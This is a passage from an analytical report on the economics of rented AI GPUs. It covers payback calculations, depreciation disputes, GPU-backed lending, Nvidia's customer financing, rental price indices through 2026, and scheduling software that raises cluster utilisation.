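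The server and network need about 1,450 watts per GPU, and cooling and other building loads bring this to roughly 1,900 watts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs 15 cents an hour. If rent for the building, staff and repairs cost another 35 cents, the total running cost is 50 cents an hour, or $4,380 a year. For simplicity, the estimate assumes the same running cost when the chip is idle. The yearly income after running costs is then:

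yearly income = hourly price × share of hours rented × 8,760 − $4,380

At $2.50 an hour and with 80% of hours rented, the GPU brings in $17,520 a year, or $13,140 after running costs. The neocloud recovers the $40,000 it spent in about three years. The table shows the same calculation for other prices, leaving out interest, tax and resale value.

| Hourly price | Income per year | Time to recover the cost | Result after 3 years | Result after 6 years |
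|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50 | $6,100 | 6.5 years | −$21,600 | −$3,200 |
| $2.00 | $9,600 | 4.2 years | −$11,100 | +$17,800 |
| $2.50 | $13,100 | 3.0 years | −$600 | +$38,800 |
| $3.00 | $16,600 | 2.4 years | +$9,900 | +$59,900 |
| $4.00 | $23,700 | 1.7 years | +$31,000 | +$101,900 |

The neocloud needs an average price of $2.53 an hour to break even if the chip lasts three years, but only $1.58 if it lasts six. At $2.00, it would therefore lose money on a chip that lasts three years but profit on one that lasts six. The share of hours rented matters about as much as the price. At $2.50 an hour, the neocloud recovers the cost in 4.6 years if customers rent the chip 60% of the time, and in 2.4 years if they rent it 95%.

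CoreWeave's accounts offer a rough check on these prices. Its active power averaged about 605 megawatts in 2025 (halfway between the figures at the start and end of the year), so its revenue was around $8.4 million per megawatt. That would be $1.40 per installed GPU per hour, including idle hours, if all the power had gone to Hoppers, or $2.00 if it had all gone to GB200s. If customers rented 80% of the hours, rental prices would be $1.75 to $2.50 per hour. CoreWeave also sells storage and software, so its revenue from the chips alone was a little lower.

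Prices usually change over a chip's life, though. If the H100 rents for $3.00 in its first year and the price then falls by 20% a year, the neocloud recovers its cost in about 3.3 years. After six years it has made about $11,000, compared with $59,900 at a constant $3.00. About three-quarters of the income comes in the first three years.

### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys a GPU for $40,000, it spreads the cost in its accounts over the years it expects to use the chip. The annual charge is about $6,700 over six years, or $13,300 over three. Assuming a longer life makes early profits look better but doesn't change how much cash the chip brings in.

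CoreWeave depreciates its equipment over six years. It switched from five years in 2023, citing advances in hardware, software and data centre design, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026) in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*. On $25 billion of equipment, going back to five years would add about $208 million to costs every quarter, as much as CoreWeave's operating income in the third quarter of 2026. CoreWeave probably has more equipment than this, since it planned to spend at least $37 billion in 2026 alone, although some of that pays for buildings and for chips that aren't running yet.

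The best-known sceptic is the investor Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the American housing crash of 2008. In November 2025 he argued that large technology companies were exaggerating their profits by assuming that chips last longer than they do. He estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028.

If power is scarce, a GPU owner might earn more by removing H100s that still work and using their electricity for newer chips. Nvidia releases a new generation every year or two, and each does far more work than the last for the same electricity. On Epoch AI's index, a GB300 has about 25 times an H100's capacity for running agents but needs far less than 25 times the power.

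The companies disagree about how long their equipment will last. In 2025 Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was changing faster, while Meta raised its assumption to five and a half years.

Defenders of longer lifetimes reply that customers still want old chips. In October 2026 the venture capital firm a16z made this argument using rental data from Ornn, which tracks GPU prices. CoreWeave expects its A100s and H100s to keep working alongside Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Smaller models don't need a rack of 72 GPUs, and software written for an old chip still runs on it.

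Owners also have good reason to keep running old chips they have already paid for. In the example above, an H100 adds to its owner's cash as long as it earns more than 50 cents an hour and the owner has no better use for the power.

But a chip can be useful for six years and still lose most of its value in three. If the price falls by 20% a year, the H100 in the example still covers its running costs in its sixth year, as the defenders say, but its income that year is only about $2,500, against a depreciation charge of $6,700. The accounts would show a profit of almost $10,000 in the first year and losses from the fourth year on, as the sceptics fear.

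High rents in 2026 are also weak evidence about the future, because almost any working chip is valuable when there aren't enough new ones. The H100 came out in 2022 and won't be six years old until 2028. By then the supply of newer chips may have caught up with demand.

The six-year assumption is easier to defend for chips with long contracts. If a customer has agreed to pay for five years, the owner's main risks are the sixth year and the chance that the customer stops paying. The assumption is much more optimistic for chips that a neocloud rents out by the hour.

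### Loans secured on GPUs

A neocloud rarely has enough money to buy all the chips its customers have ordered, so it borrows against the chips and the contracts. CoreWeave typically signs a take-or-pay contract, then takes out a loan that it draws on in stages as it buys the equipment. The customer's payments cover the running costs and repay the loan. If CoreWeave stops paying, the lender can take the chips.

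The interest rate depends heavily on who has promised to pay. Cape Fear Advisors reports that CoreWeave pays about 7% on a loan from March 2026 that is secured on equipment serving Meta. The lender relies mainly on Meta's contract for repayment and in most circumstances has no claim on the rest of CoreWeave. CoreWeave pays 9 to 11% on loans it guarantees itself, except the first, from July 2023, on which it pays 15%. That rate may be so high partly because lending against GPUs was new at the time.

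Lenders also protect themselves by financing only a share of the GPUs' cost, known as the advance rate. CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan from August 2026 covers 70% of the cost of the GPUs at an effective rate of about 11%. For the H100 in the example, this would be a loan of $28,000. Repaying it in equal instalments over four and a half years would cost about $7,900 a year. To cover repayments and running costs, the neocloud would need to rent out the chip for at least $1.75 an hour, again assuming that customers rent it 80% of the time. At $1.50 it would fall short by about $1,800 a year, though the chip would still earn more than it costs to run.

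A lender that is repaid within about four and a half years is less exposed than the owner to the dispute over depreciation, because it has its money back before the sixth year, when the chip may be worth very little. A sharp fall in rents during the first few years is a bigger danger to the lender, unless a customer has already agreed to pay.

In CoreWeave's earlier loans of this type, the customers' contracts lasted at least as long as the loan. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), an announcement by the law firm that advised CoreWeave, the contracts for the August loan end before the loan does. CoreWeave will therefore have to find new customers for the chips before it has finished repaying the lenders. This probably helps explain why the loan is more expensive than the one based on Meta's contract.

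In late 2026 lenders reportedly cut their advance rates, the share of the GPUs' cost they would lend, from 80% to 50%. A cut of that size would reduce a neocloud's purchases by 60% unless it found more money elsewhere. For example, a neocloud with $80 million of its own could buy 4,000 GPUs at $40,000 each instead of 10,000.

Published deals suggest the cut didn't apply to everyone. In December SpaceX agreed to lease up to $51.3 billion of GPUs from a company managed by the investment firm Apollo. SpaceX pays 15% up front, and Apollo's company finances the other 85% at a rate of about 8.3%. The lease works much like a loan, since SpaceX repays the cost of each batch over 4.75 years. But SpaceX has a strong credit rating, so the deal is weak evidence of the terms a small neocloud could get.

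A lender's claim on the chips is also less useful than a claim on an office building. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) describes a $5 billion financing from June 2025 for xAI, now part of SpaceX. If xAI defaulted, the lenders could take over its Colossus cluster and rent it out until they had recovered their money. McNulty points out that around 9% of data centre GPUs fail each year, and that a cluster's value depends on the people who know how to keep it working. Lenders who took over the cluster might lose those people.

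Another problem with using GPUs as security is that neoclouds are most likely to default when rents are low, which is also when their chips are worth least. If several defaulted at once, their lenders would all try to rent out or sell similar chips, which would push prices down further.

Borrowing also became more expensive in autumn 2026, when the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates. The Information's *Are GPU Loans Safe From Rising Rates?* reports that investors were growing more sceptical at the same time. In November CoreWeave said it didn't intend to issue more unsecured parent-company debt through 2027 at the yields investors were then asking. Instead, it planned a loan tied to customer contracts, which Dina reports would cost 7 to 7.5%, about half the yield on its riskier bonds. It also expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months, which would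 make some customers an important source of finance.

### Nvidia's support for its customers

Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave and in other companies that buy its chips. Critics call this circular financing because some of Nvidia's money returns to it as revenue. If Nvidia invested $1 billion in a neocloud that borrowed 70% of the cost of its equipment, the neocloud could buy $3.3 billion of equipment, most of it from Nvidia. Nvidia would report those sales as revenue even if the neocloud later failed to find enough customers.

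The amounts grew much larger in 2026. In August Nvidia announced preliminary agreements with six financial firms for financing platforms that should eventually raise more than $500 billion, according to Makhana Mornings' *Who carries the risk when AI chips are financed?* (2026). That month Nvidia also announced a $105 billion guarantee for PORTS-Pike, a data centre under construction in Ohio for OpenAI. In return, OpenAI promised to use only Nvidia equipment there.

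Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang's removal. She answered some of the criticism in November, as Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026) reports. The guarantee for OpenAI applies only once financing, land, power and computing equipment purchases are under way, so Nvidia owes nothing if the project stalls before then. Kress said this clarified the existing terms and that Nvidia was looking carefully at which companies it helps. She had reportedly cut the guarantee from $250 billion before Huang left.

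Her answer deals with only part of the problem. The conditions protect Nvidia against projects that never get started, but the critics are more worried about data centres that open and then can't attract enough paying customers. Nvidia could then have to pay out on the guarantee just as demand for its new chips was falling. Its promise to pay for CoreWeave's unsold capacity carries the same risk.

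Nvidia can afford large losses, since it earned $64.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of the demand also appears to come from people who use AI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure that quarter but had an operating loss of only $567 million, so its customers must have covered most of the cost. Circular financing is a bigger concern for companies with few paying customers, which depend on continued support from Nvidia and lenders.

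Some of those companies are already finding it harder to borrow. In Indonesia, banks underwrote a $3.1 billion loan for a company called ZanKore in September, but missed their October target for sharing it with other lenders. Nvidia's support for the project was to include a contract covering unsold capacity, but the contract's terms were still unfinished in early December.

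## What a GPU-hour costs and what the price shows

In mid-October 2026, the published price of an hour on an H100 depended on the source. It was $2.74 in an index of completed neocloud rentals. The median of 36 advertised on-demand prices from 34 providers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Nebius's list price was $4.50.

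The first two figures aren't directly comparable because they cover different data and slightly different dates. Part of the gap arises because the transaction index gives more weight to larger rentals, and large customers usually negotiate a discount. If two customers rent 10 H100s each at $3.60 per GPU-hour and a third rents 1,000 at $2.70, the median of the three prices is $3.60, but the average across all the GPUs is $2.72.

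### Why one chip has many prices

Committing for longer usually lowers the price. In December 2025 an H100 cost $2.20 to $3.00 an hour on demand but $1.45 to $2.00 under a one-year contract, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The discount can disappear when customers worry that they won't find chips later. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that some customers were paying more than the on-demand price to secure chips for the future, citing data from Silicon Data, a company that tracks GPU prices.

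Spot rentals are normally the cheapest, but not always. In early 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, according to SemiAnalysis's *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026).

The price also depends on the provider. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle left their prices largely unchanged in 2025 while smaller companies cut theirs, according to TrendForce's summary of a Financial Times article. Customers who already keep their data and software with a hyperscaler may accept a higher price to avoid moving them.

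The type of network and the size of the cluster matter too, because GPUs without fast links between servers can't train a large model together. A price per GPU-hour leaves out this difference unless both are listed with it.

### How the indices collect prices

SemiAnalysis publishes two kinds of price for the H100. Its composite index collects prices every hour from hyperscalers, neoclouds, marketplaces and resellers. Each provider contributes at most one price an hour, and hyperscalers get more weight than the others. If a provider's price is missing, the index uses the last one for a while, and it rejects implausibly large price jumps. These rules stop a single faulty listing from moving the index, but they could also make the index slow to reflect a real crash.

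The other is a monthly survey of one-year contracts. SemiAnalysis asks more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers what they pay or charge, and reports the middle half of the answers. It checks the answers against completed deals, including some it arranged itself. It adds the survey results to the composite index gradually, so a sudden change in contract prices doesn't make the index jump.

Silicon Data tracks on-demand prices at neoclouds and other providers, and has an affiliated broker called Compute Exchange. Ornn, another price tracker, calculates its index from completed rentals. S&P, which publishes reference prices for oil and other commodities under the name Platts, started an index of American GPU prices in late November 2026.

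These methods can give very different results for the same chip. In early December a B200 cost $8.92 an hour on Ornn's index and $6.62 on SemiAnalysis's, according to InternetUA's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. Over the previous three months, Ornn's index had risen 40%, from $6.38, and SemiAnalysis's had risen 20%, from $5.52. SemiAnalysis's composite probably rose more slowly because it includes advertised prices, which providers don't change very often.

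### The fall from 2023 to 2025

SemiAnalysis's history of H100 prices shows how much the two measures can differ:

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
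| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

*$2 H100s*, by Eugene Cheah in Latent Space, is the best-known account of the 2023 price peak and what followed. H100s first rented for about $4.70 an hour, then for over $8 as founders rushed to train models that would impress investors. At $4.70 or more, an owner could recover the cost of a chip in less than a year and a half. An H100 rented at $8 for every hour of the year brings in only about $70,000, so Cheah's claim that the chip would then earn more than $100,000 a year is too high.

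Most customers who could commit for a year paid far less than $8. The one-year price was around $3 in late 2023, less than half the composite, though a new customer might have to wait months for the chips. Short-term prices rose so high because few H100s were available immediately.

The high rents attracted a lot of investment, but chips take a long time to arrive, and shipping delays made the wait longer. Cheah argues that this lag made high prices look permanent for most of 2023. When the chips arrived, many companies tried to rent them out at once. By the end of 2024 the composite had fallen by 41%, and one-year contracts cost about $2 per GPU-hour.

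Prices kept falling in 2025 because of competition. SemiAnalysis describes neoclouds cutting prices to rent out spare GPUs. Nearly everyone expected the H100 to get even cheaper once Blackwell chips, which do the same work at a lower cost, became common. Carmen Li, Silicon Data's chief executive, recalls in theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange* that people asked why anyone needed a price index if prices would fall forever.

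### The rise in 2026

Prices turned around at the start of 2026. Li found that on-demand prices at neoclouds had risen by 15 to 20% since January for the A100, H100 and B200 alike. The increases since then have been much larger for some chips:

| Price | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contract | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| H100, Nebius on-demand | $2.95 (May) | $4.50 (October) | +53% |
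| B300, Nebius on-demand | $6.10 (May) | $9.50 (October) | +56% |
| B200, SemiAnalysis composite | $3.68 (April) | $6.62 (December) | +80% |

Demand rose first, and SemiAnalysis attributes much of the increase to coding agents. It notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to over $25 billion in one quarter. Image and video generators and cheap open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) also added to demand. By March, SemiAnalysis found it almost impossible to rent an H100, H200 or B200 for any length of time. When it looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half of the providers it asked had sold out.

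Supply also grew more slowly than planned, partly because the price of ordinary server memory rose about fivefold in a year. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost, and some neoclouds then postponed or cancelled purchases because the expected rents no longer justified the price of the servers.

Meanwhile, few chips came back onto the market. AI developers renewed their H100 contracts, sometimes at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and customers with on-demand GPUs kept them in case they couldn't get them again. Some sublet parts of their clusters.

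The largest published increases came in the autumn. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that Nebius raised its on-demand prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 by 17 to 21% from 1 October. Nebius's managers said they could already sell all of the company's 2027 capacity on the terms of its latest contracts. The new prices apply to only a small part of Nebius's business, so they are better evidence of GPU scarcity than of how much more the company would earn.

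In July, Jing Sima, a strategist at the investment research company BCA Research, told an audience that rents for new chips were still firm but those for older chips had slipped, according to Yicai (第一财经). She regards rents for older chips as an early warning, because small businesses cut their budgets first while large customers wait for newer models.

Prices also differed widely between chips in the week to 28 November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The last column divides each price by the chip's speed in H100-equivalents.

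| Chip | Price per hour | Change in a week | Price per H100e-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | +2.1% | $2.95 |
| H200 | $6.88 | +14.7% | $6.88 |
| B200 | $9.52 | +4.7% | $4.19 |
| B300 | $10.85 | −5.7% | $4.77 |

The H100's hourly rental price was only slightly above SemiAnalysis's January composite of $2.82. The two figures come from different measures, but they suggest that the price rose little over the year, despite Nebius's increases. Most of the rise in on-demand rental prices came from newer chips.

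The H200 cost 2.3 times as much as the H100, although both have the same peak speed. Customers were paying for the H200's larger memory, and memory also helps explain Blackwell's high rents. On Epoch AI's index of inference performance, a B300 can do about 13 times as much agentic work as an H100, but it rented for only 3.7 times as much. A company running agents could pay $10.85 an hour for a B300 and still spend less per task than on H100s.

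Nvidia has used the rents of older chips to argue that they don't become obsolete quickly, according to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA’s Older GPUs Still Earn Rent*. Like a16z's version of the argument, Nvidia's relies on rents from a time when nearly every chip was scarce.

### The reports of a surplus in late November

In the same week that three of those four prices rose, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply" that had built up within weeks. Some long-term leases had become 30 to 40% cheaper, and server makers were cutting prices and offering faster delivery to clear their stock, according to a summary in Faisal (2026), *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*.

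A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that brokers had seen AI startups quietly trying to offload rented servers. Faisal adds that one of these startups earned tens of millions of dollars a month from its AI business, so it probably wasn't desperate for money. It had signed a long contract and didn't need all the chips between training runs.

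SpaceX reportedly cut the price it charges for renting Blackwell GPUs from $15.50 an hour to about $11 (Parekh, 2026, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). That is a 29% cut, but $15.50 was far above the usual price. Google's agreement with SpaceX works out at about $11.50 per GPU-hour, so the new price is close to what a large customer had already agreed to pay. It is also slightly higher than the B300's market price that week.

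Parekh also reported that Anthropic was returning chips, said to be 50,000 H200s. That would be only about 2% of Anthropic's estimated fleet. Faisal reported that Anthropic had recently taken over spare capacity from SpaceX's AI business, presumably at a large discount. If both reports are right, Anthropic may have been replacing older chips with newer ones rather than using less computing.

Falling prices for long leases are harder to dismiss, but they can occur while hourly prices hold steady. The price of a three-year lease depends partly on what people expect chips to cost in the second and third years. If a GPU rents for $9 an hour today and everyone expects that price to last, a three-year lease would cost about $9 an hour. If people then come to expect $9 in the first year, $5 in the second and $3 in the third, the fair price of the lease drops 37% to $5.67 an hour, even though today's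 hourly price hasn't changed.

Export rules explain part of the extra supply. In November the United States restricted Chinese customers' remote access to advanced chips, and some providers stopped serving those customers. TechCrunch reported that Ornn saw a slight drop in on-demand prices when the restrictions took effect but described it as a one-time event, and that Silicon Data found no sign of weaker demand in the following weeks.

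The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that the ban might return about one gigawatt of computing to other customers. That would be 0.7 to 1.2 million H100e, depending on the mix of Hoppers and Blackwells. Chip companies sell that much in one to two weeks at the pace estimated for the third quarter of 2026. The returned capacity could still affect rents noticeably for a while, because all of it would reach the rental market at once.

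The rules may also have left servers unsold. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia had asked manufacturers to hold back shipments to four countries in Southeast Asia. Other buyers may have lacked the money, since lenders were reportedly financing a smaller share of each purchase. Some may have lacked the power to run the servers. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) reported in October that Amazon was receiving billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia racks a month, some of them for sites without electricity. So servers can pile up in warehouses while rents for working chips stay high.

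The surplus may also be in the wrong kind of cluster. In early December Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said that rents were rising sharply for large clusters with fast links and falling for smaller ones without them. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports that prices were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without fast networks, while customers who wanted at least 1,024 GPUs couldn't find enough even at a higher price. These ranges overlap, so the network seems to matter more than the size. Musk has a reason to say this, because SpaceX rents out some of the largest clusters in the world, but the difference would explain how startups could struggle to get rid of spare servers while the leading developers were still looking for more.

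There was also some evidence of weaker demand. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that paid use of large AI models, measured in tokens, rose by 79% in a month, but the average price per token fell by 39%. Spending therefore grew by only 8%, compared with 40% in October. This matters for rents because companies that sell tokens must pay for their GPUs out of that spending. However, the evidence covers only one month, and GPU rents rose during it.

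Most likely, the newest chips were still scarce but people had begun to expect the scarcity to end sooner. The export rules and the startups' spare servers probably added to that impression. A glut would show up in hourly prices within weeks, because owners of idle chips would compete to rent them out, and none had shown up by early December. But the reports of surplus came from brokers, who deal with spare capacity every day and might notice a change before it appears in the indices.

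### What rents can show about scarcity

Neither high prices nor steady rents show whether there is a shortage. The clearest example of steady rents during a shortage is from early 2026. SemiAnalysis's composite index for the H100 stayed between $2.80 and $2.83 from January to March, while the price of one-year contracts rose by about a third and on-demand H100s sold out.

The index missed the change because providers of on-demand GPUs set a fixed price and rarely change it, so when demand rises, the share of GPUs in use goes up first. An advertised price of $3.00 is of little use if no GPUs are available at that price. SemiAnalysis therefore considers the share in use a better sign of short-term demand than the price.

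The on-demand market is also small, because most rental spending goes through privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. The largest are four- or five-year deals in which an AI developer rents a whole cluster of 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 GB300s. No index of advertised prices includes these deals, so outsiders usually have to estimate the price from the deal's total value.

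Small changes in these contracts can have a big effect on hourly prices. Suppose a market has 100,000 GPUs, with 95,000 under contract and 5,000 available by the hour. If customers no longer need 2,500 of their reserved GPUs and sublet them by the hour, the hourly supply rises by half. The price may fall sharply, even though the total number of GPUs hasn't changed and only 2.5% of them were sublet. Similarly, the price may rise when customers hold on to GPUs they aren't using.

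The hourly price is also a poor guide to what most users pay. The B200's price in late November was $4.19 per H100e-hour, compared with the average of about $1.15 estimated earlier for Anthropic's fleet. Applying the latest index price to a company's whole fleet would greatly overstate its costs, and doing the same for a neocloud would overstate its income.

Even accurate price data don't show why prices changed. When memory became more expensive in early 2026, neoclouds needed higher rents to justify buying new servers, so some of the increase in rents reflected a shortage of memory rather than of GPUs. Rents can also rise when chips lack power, because customers can't use them. To tell these causes apart, an analyst also needs to know how many chips are running, how many are idle and how long new customers have to wait.

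Contract terms are another sign of how scarce GPUs are, because a provider can improve an offer without changing its list price. In spring 2026 neoclouds could insist on larger upfront payments, longer contracts and start dates that suited them. If the surplus reported in November is spreading, providers would probably relax some of those terms before cutting list prices.

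## Software that gets more use out of scarce GPUs

Few customers use the full capacity of the GPUs they rent. Software can recover some of the wasted time and speed. Estimates of how much is wasted depend on the definition of "utilisation".

If a startup reserves an H100 for a whole day, the cloud company counts the chip as 100% utilised, because the startup has paid for all 24 hours. The startup's training program might run for 12 hours, while its engineers spend the rest of the day preparing data and fixing errors, so the chip is busy 50% of the time. If the program reaches 30% of the chip's peak speed while it runs, the GPU does 15% of the arithmetic it could have done that day.

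### What utilisation figures measure

Nvidia's standard monitoring tool reports the share of time in which any program is running on the chip. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that this figure can be 100% even if the program uses only one of an A100's 108 computing units. More detailed counters give the share of units that are active, but an active unit may only be waiting for data. An H100 generating answers for one user at a time, as in the first section's example, can look fully busy while using about 0.3% of its arithmetic speed. Electricity use isn't a reliable guide either, because GPUs can draw a lot of power while doing almost nothing, as *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes.

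For training, engineers often use model FLOP utilisation (MFU), the share of peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs:

MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ peak speed

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 10 billion weights needs 60 billion operations per token. If each H100 processes 5,000 tokens a second, it does 300 trillion useful operations a second, or 30% of its 16-bit peak.

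Published results are often lower. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady training and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. *EngGPT2* (2026), which describes an open language model, reports an average of 21% in the main training run but 8% in a later stage on 64 GPUs. At xAI, which had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs at the time, MFU was around 11%, according to a person who told The Information about an internal memo.

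MFU can also be wrong, because engineers have to calculate the number of operations themselves. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) traces one set of inflated results to training software that counted about three times too many operations. The corrected MFU was 18%.

Figures for whole clusters vary even more. The lowest comes from Cast AI, which found average GPU utilisation of 5% in companies' clusters before they turned on its automation software. Cast AI sells that software, so it benefits from showing a lot of waste. *NotebookOS* (2025) finds that GPUs reserved for notebooks, the interactive sessions in which researchers write and test code, were idle over 81% of the time. The largest study, *Heterogeneity at Hyperscale* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), followed 155,410 GPUs in a cluster shared by 81 departments of the Chinese company Alibaba.

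| Source | GPUs | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Alibaba's shared cluster | GPUs assigned to jobs | 93% |
| Li and colleagues | Alibaba's online services | Computing units active (median) | 6% |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | A Princeton research cluster | Computing units active (average) | 29% |
| *NotebookOS* | Notebook sessions | Reserved time in use | under 19% |
| Cast AI | Companies' clusters | Average utilisation | 5% |
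| *EngGPT2* | Main training run, up to 512 GPUs | MFU | 21% |
| The Information | xAI | MFU | about 11% |

Almost all the GPUs in Alibaba's cluster are assigned to jobs, but its online services leave most of the computing units in their GPUs idle. Better scheduling can raise the share of GPUs that are assigned. Getting more work out of an assigned GPU takes other methods, such as sharing it or serving more users at once.

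### How a scheduler divides up a cluster

On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler assigns GPUs to jobs. Many universities use Slurm, which comes from scientific supercomputing. Companies often use Kubernetes, which engineers first built to keep web services running, and add tools such as Kueue to queue large jobs.

A user submits a job with a list of what it needs, such as 64 GPUs, 512 CPU cores and at most 20 hours of run time. The scheduler checks the request against the user's quota and puts the job in a queue, usually ranked by priority and waiting time. The job starts when enough GPUs are free and keeps them until it finishes or reaches its time limit.

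Large training jobs need all their GPUs at once. If two jobs each need 64 GPUs on a cluster of 100, and each gets 50, neither can start and all 100 sit idle. Gang scheduling avoids this by starting a job only when all its GPUs are available. The drawback is that free GPUs sit idle until the rest are available. If 40 GPUs are free now and the other 60 will be free in five hours, the scheduler can use the 40 for smaller jobs that will finish by then, a technique called backfilling.

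Backfilling works badly if users can't predict how long their jobs will take. At Princeton, Sheinberg and colleagues found that only about a fifth of the time limits were within a factor of two of the actual running time, and a third of jobs ran into their limit. The median wait was nearly two hours for one GPU and two days for several, even though only 29% of the computing units were active on average. The study covered just ten days in autumn 2024, but it shows that a long queue doesn't prove a cluster is working at full capacity.

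Free GPUs can also be in the wrong places. If a job takes two of a server's eight GPUs, a job that needs a whole server can't use the other six. Li and colleagues found that 28% of Alibaba's idle GPUs couldn't serve a request for eight GPUs and 128 CPU cores, mainly because the servers had run out of free CPUs. The cluster could fit 32 jobs of 128 H20s each if the GPUs could be anywhere, but only 17 if each job had to stay under one network switch. For A100s, the same requirement cut the number from eight to zero.

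Alibaba's engineers regularly move running jobs together to empty whole servers. In a replay of two months of data, this reduced the number of partly filled servers by 20%. They can't move 40% of tasks, because users have marked them as too important to disturb.

Even a job that has its GPUs may not start. Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, examined 40 million records from the same cluster and found that 53% never became ready to run, although the server had enough GPUs. Most of these records are low-priority jobs and many are short, so this doesn't mean half of the GPU time was lost. In a simulation, the share of GPUs held by jobs that never start fell from 44% to 27% when the jobs most likely to start were admitted first. Working jobs would get GPUs sooner, but someone would still have to fix the jobs that don't start.

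### Lending out idle GPUs

Teams like to reserve more GPUs than they usually need, and priorities let other people use the spare ones. *No Idle GPUs* (Kafonek and Dorsey, 2026) explains how the video-generation company Runway does this with Kueue. In its example, three teams have reserved 80, 40 and 32 GPUs but are using 64, 24 and 0, which leaves 64 idle. Experiments in a shared queue run on those 64 borrowed GPUs.

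When a team wants its GPUs back, Kueue stops the lowest-priority jobs on borrowed GPUs, beginning with those that started most recently. Each stopped job returns to the queue and later resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. The handover can take 20 to 30 minutes. Runway's GPU utilisation rose by more than 20 percentage points, though Kafonek and Dorsey don't give the starting level. Runway's researchers now also borrow GPUs at night that serve its customers by day (Dorsey and Kafonek, *Borrowing the Night*, 2026).

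Alibaba does the same on a much larger scale. A department can mark a job as on standby for a rebate. The job then gives up its GPUs but keeps its software loaded so it can restart quickly. Around midnight, departments release up to 10,000 GPU-hours this way, and low-priority jobs use about 90% of that time. When the owner returns, a low-priority job gets up to 60 seconds to save its work and takes 13 seconds on average. With low-priority jobs included, the share of GPUs assigned rises from 68% to 93%.

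The choice of which job to stop affects how much work is lost. Alibaba's scheduler estimates the loss as:

lost work = number of GPUs × time since the last checkpoint

A job on eight GPUs that saved its progress ten minutes ago would lose 80 GPU-minutes if stopped, while one on four GPUs that last saved 40 minutes ago would lose 160. If a new job needs four GPUs, the scheduler stops the larger job because less work would be lost. Li and colleagues found that low-priority jobs finished in 24% less time than under a simpler scheduler that randomly chose which jobs to stop.

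### Sharing one GPU

Several programs can share a GPU in three main ways. With time slicing, they take turns of a fraction of a second each. Nvidia's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets them run at the same time on different computing units, but a demanding program can slow down the others. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into up to seven parts, each with its own computing units and memory. Programs in different parts hardly affect each other, but they can't use each other's idle capacity.

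Many jobs are small enough to share a GPU. Three-quarters of single-GPU jobs at Princeton never used more than 20% of the memory and kept fewer than 20% of the computing units active on average. But sharing is rare at Alibaba, because programs interfere with each other and large models fill the memory. In Alibaba's online services, generative models take up 94% of GPU memory but use only 5% of the computing units. Li and colleagues suggest pairing them with older kinds of model, which use 20% of the memory, but on those figures a typical pair would need slightly more memory than one GPU has.

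Gains in practice can be modest. *Harvest* (2026) cites a system at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in which sharing raised GPU memory use from 42% to 48%.

### Aegaeon

Companies that offer many models have a bigger opportunity to get more use out of their GPUs, because most of the models are idle most of the time. *Aegaeon* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied Alibaba's online model marketplace, where customers pay to use models that Alibaba runs. About 94% of its 779 models received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 GPUs.

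The obvious solution is to load a model when a request arrives and replace it when the answer is finished. This saves less than one might expect, because answers take a long time to write. If each of M models receives λ requests a second and an answer takes T seconds, the expected number of models in use at any moment is:

active models = M × (1 − e^(−λT))

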